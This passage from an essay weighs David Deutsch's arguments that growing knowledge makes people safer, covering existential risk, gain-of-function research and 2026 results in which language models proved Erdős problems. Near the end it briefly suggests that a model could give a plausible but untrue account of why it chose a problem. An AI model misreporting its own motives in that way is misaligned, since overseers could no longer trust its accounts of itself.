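He prefers the first case because fundamental knowledge protects people even against dangers they have not thought of. For example, researchers designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, because they had already spent years learning how to use messenger RNA. But fundamental knowledge also creates dangers nobody has thought of. The physicists who discovered the neutron in 1932 were not looking for a weapon, but their discovery helped make the atomic bomb possible. Whether the next great discovery will remove more dangers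 than it adds depends on what it is, and Popper says nobody can know that in advance.

Deutsch concludes that people should draw faster. But in the urn, speed makes no difference, because ten draws carry the same risk whether they take a year or a century. Speed helps only if something else threatens people while they wait, such as a plague, an asteroid or an enemy who is also drawing. Ord puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds a risk of about one in 100,000. Deutsch thinks the natural risk is higher than that, since every other human species has died out and ours nearly did. But he also told Patel that an asteroid that would once have killed everyone would now merely mean higher taxes, so by his own account much of that danger has gone.

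The order of the draws may matter more than their speed. Patel asked Deutsch about gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a virus to study it, sometimes making it more dangerous. Deutsch was suspicious of any rule that would make all laboratories stop. But he agreed that waiting until a laboratory was secure could be reasonable in principle, and he called what to discover first a problem of scheduling. People who want companies to slow down until researchers know how to control more powerful models make the same kind of argument.

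Patel also put to Deutsch the economist Tyler Cowen's point that destroying things costs much less than building them. Deutsch replied that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation, and that they could not end it now even if they tried, because some would survive any war. This does not settle Cowen's worry about what happens as weapons get cheaper. Deutsch came closer to an answer when he discussed the urn with Walker, saying that a few people may work on ways to destroy civilisation but far more could work on countermeasures. He admits that not enough of them do, and he wants more research on defending people against artificial pandemics, for instance, which suggests he does not think progress is automatic.

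### Has knowledge ever destroyed a civilisation?

Deutsch also appeals to history. He told Walker that many civilisations perished because they lacked a little knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, but "not a single civilisation was destroyed through creating too much scientific knowledge". This looks like induction, the inference from past cases to future ones that Popper and Deutsch both reject. Russell's chicken could have used the same reasoning to conclude from the farmer's past visits that he would never harm it.

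The charge is not quite fair, because Deutsch adds "if you're going to be Bayesian". He means that the record favours him even by his opponents' standards, and he can fairly argue from premises he doesn't share. But the record gives him no support by his own standards. He has only his explanation of why knowledge makes people resilient, which has to compete with explanations of why some knowledge is dangerous.

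Even a Bayesian should not make much of the record. Before 1945 nobody had scientific knowledge that could plausibly destroy a civilisation, so the relevant history is 81 years long. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 per cent risk of doing so every year, the chance of getting through those years safely would still have been

0.99^81 ≈ 0.44.

People's survival so far is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk is much below 1 per cent.

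Knowledge has helped some societies to destroy others. In the discussion of Deutsch's talk, a defender argued that free and peaceful societies progress faster than violent ones. A critic cited Nazi Germany as a counterexample, but withdrew it when somebody pointed out that the Nazis had driven out many of their best scientists. The critic kept the example of the violent European colonisers who won outright in North America and Australia. The colonisers had the knowledge, though Deutsch can say that the people they conquered knew too little, which is true in a sense. People who worry about superintelligence fear that humanity will be on the losing side of a similar encounter.

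### Can language models create knowledge?

The most testable of the reassuring claims is that language models only rearrange what people already know. If so, only people produce the new knowledge that makes the future unpredictable. Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against this claim. Physics World describes an early case, a problem posed by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had worked on for sixty years. Language models had solved other Erdős problems with standard techniques. This time, instead of using probability theory as people always had, the model found a different approach that led to a proof of less than a page. In May OpenAI announced that its AI had also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

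When Patel asked Deutsch about a program that learns to make a fortune on the stock market, Deutsch said the valuable idea would be the programmer's idea of how to search for trades. He thinks most economic value comes from ideas such as the smartphone, and that "an AGI could have that idea, but no AI could". By the same reasoning, the engineers who trained the models deserve the credit for the proofs.

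The engineers deserve some credit, but they did not know the proofs. Nobody could have described the strange code inside the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before the machine produced it. If we cannot know today what we will know only tomorrow, that code was new knowledge when it appeared, and no human had created it. According to *mathematics is not rational really*, the mathematicians Hales and Gowers both cite the unit distance result as legitimately authored by an AI. The blog replies that authorship is a social convention. That may be so, but whether the result was new does not depend on who is named as its author.

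Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, grants that machines now refute conjectures and solve open problems. He argues that theorems and proofs were only ever the residue of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. Mathematicians may well agree, but a Popperian can't easily use this defence, because Popper held that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. His example was a book of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed but nobody has ever read.

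A better reply is that solving a problem differs from finding one. In September 2025 Sam Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*). The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. He thinks human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticising them.

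Deutsch deserves credit for naming a result that would change his mind. His reply also fits the mathematics of 2026, since people had chosen the famous problems, some of them long before there were computers. A proof is easier to check than a theory of how the world works, so success with proofs does not guarantee success with theories. But a language model can easily produce a plausible story about why it chose a problem, and it would be hard to tell whether the story was true.

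The reply is much weaker as reassurance, because a machine without motives of its own could still work on problems that people give it, and some of those people are criminals. Deutsch may be right that such a machine would not count as a person, but it would be dangerous if it could design a new virus on request.
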